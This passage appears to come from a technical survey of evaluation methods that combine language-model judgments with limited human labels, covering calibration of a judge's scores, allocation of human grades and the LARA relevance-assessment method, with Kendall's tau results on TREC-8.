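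On three datasets of human preferences, skipping the sorting step raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. Once the answers were sorted, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores would have removed only another 1% to 5% of the error. Sorting and linear correction mostly use the same information, and sorting is simpler.

Assigning more human grades to the groups where the judge seemed unsure was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, it reduced the error by as much as 50% and increased it by as much as 72%. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about a group of answers, but people accepted only 77% of them. Because the judge was so confident, that group received five human grades instead of 25. Liu and colleagues also found that more precise scores for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

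*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi et al., 2024) presents LARA, a search evaluation method that tries to correct a language model's confidence as people judge documents. The model first estimates the probability that each document is relevant. A person judges the document on which the model is least certain, and LARA then refits a simple regression that relates the model's probabilities to human judgments. For example, if people accept only 30% of the documents to which the model gives a 50% chance, LARA lowers those estimates and asks people to judge other documents whose relevance is now less certain. When the budget for human judgments runs out, LARA uses the corrected estimates to label the remaining documents.

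The table shows Kendall's tau between each ranking of 131 search systems in the TREC-8 contest and the ranking from the full human judgments. The model is Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | People judge 1/128 of documents | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, top documents from each system | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Model only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| People judge a random sample, model judges the rest | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
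| People judge where the model is unsure, no recalibration | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| LARA | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

LARA helps most when people judge few documents. With 1/32 of the documents, or about 2,700 human judgments, it reduced the largest drop in rank for any system from 99 places to 36. Most of the gain with that many judgments comes from recalibration, because sending people the uncertain documents without recalibrating raised tau by only 0.01. LARA can do worse than human judgments alone when the model is weaker. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1/16 of the documents, its tau was 0.85, compared with 0.88 for people alone.

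The random-sample row mixes human judgments with uncorrected ones from the model, so it doesn't test prediction-powered estimation. LARA also lacks that method's guarantee, because people judge only the documents where the model has low confidence in its judgment and may never see its high-confidence mistakes. *Metric Match* (2026) also replaces the usual random sample, using several models' judgments to choose the texts that people grade.

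LARA's recalibration treats any two documents with the same estimated probability alike, whichever system returned them. It therefore can't remove an advantage the judge gives to one particular system, such as a search engine built on the same model as the judge. The TREC-8 systems date from the 1990s, before anyone built search engines on language models, so the test couldn't reveal this problem. To detect it, people would have to judge a random sample of that system's results, including those the model is confident about.
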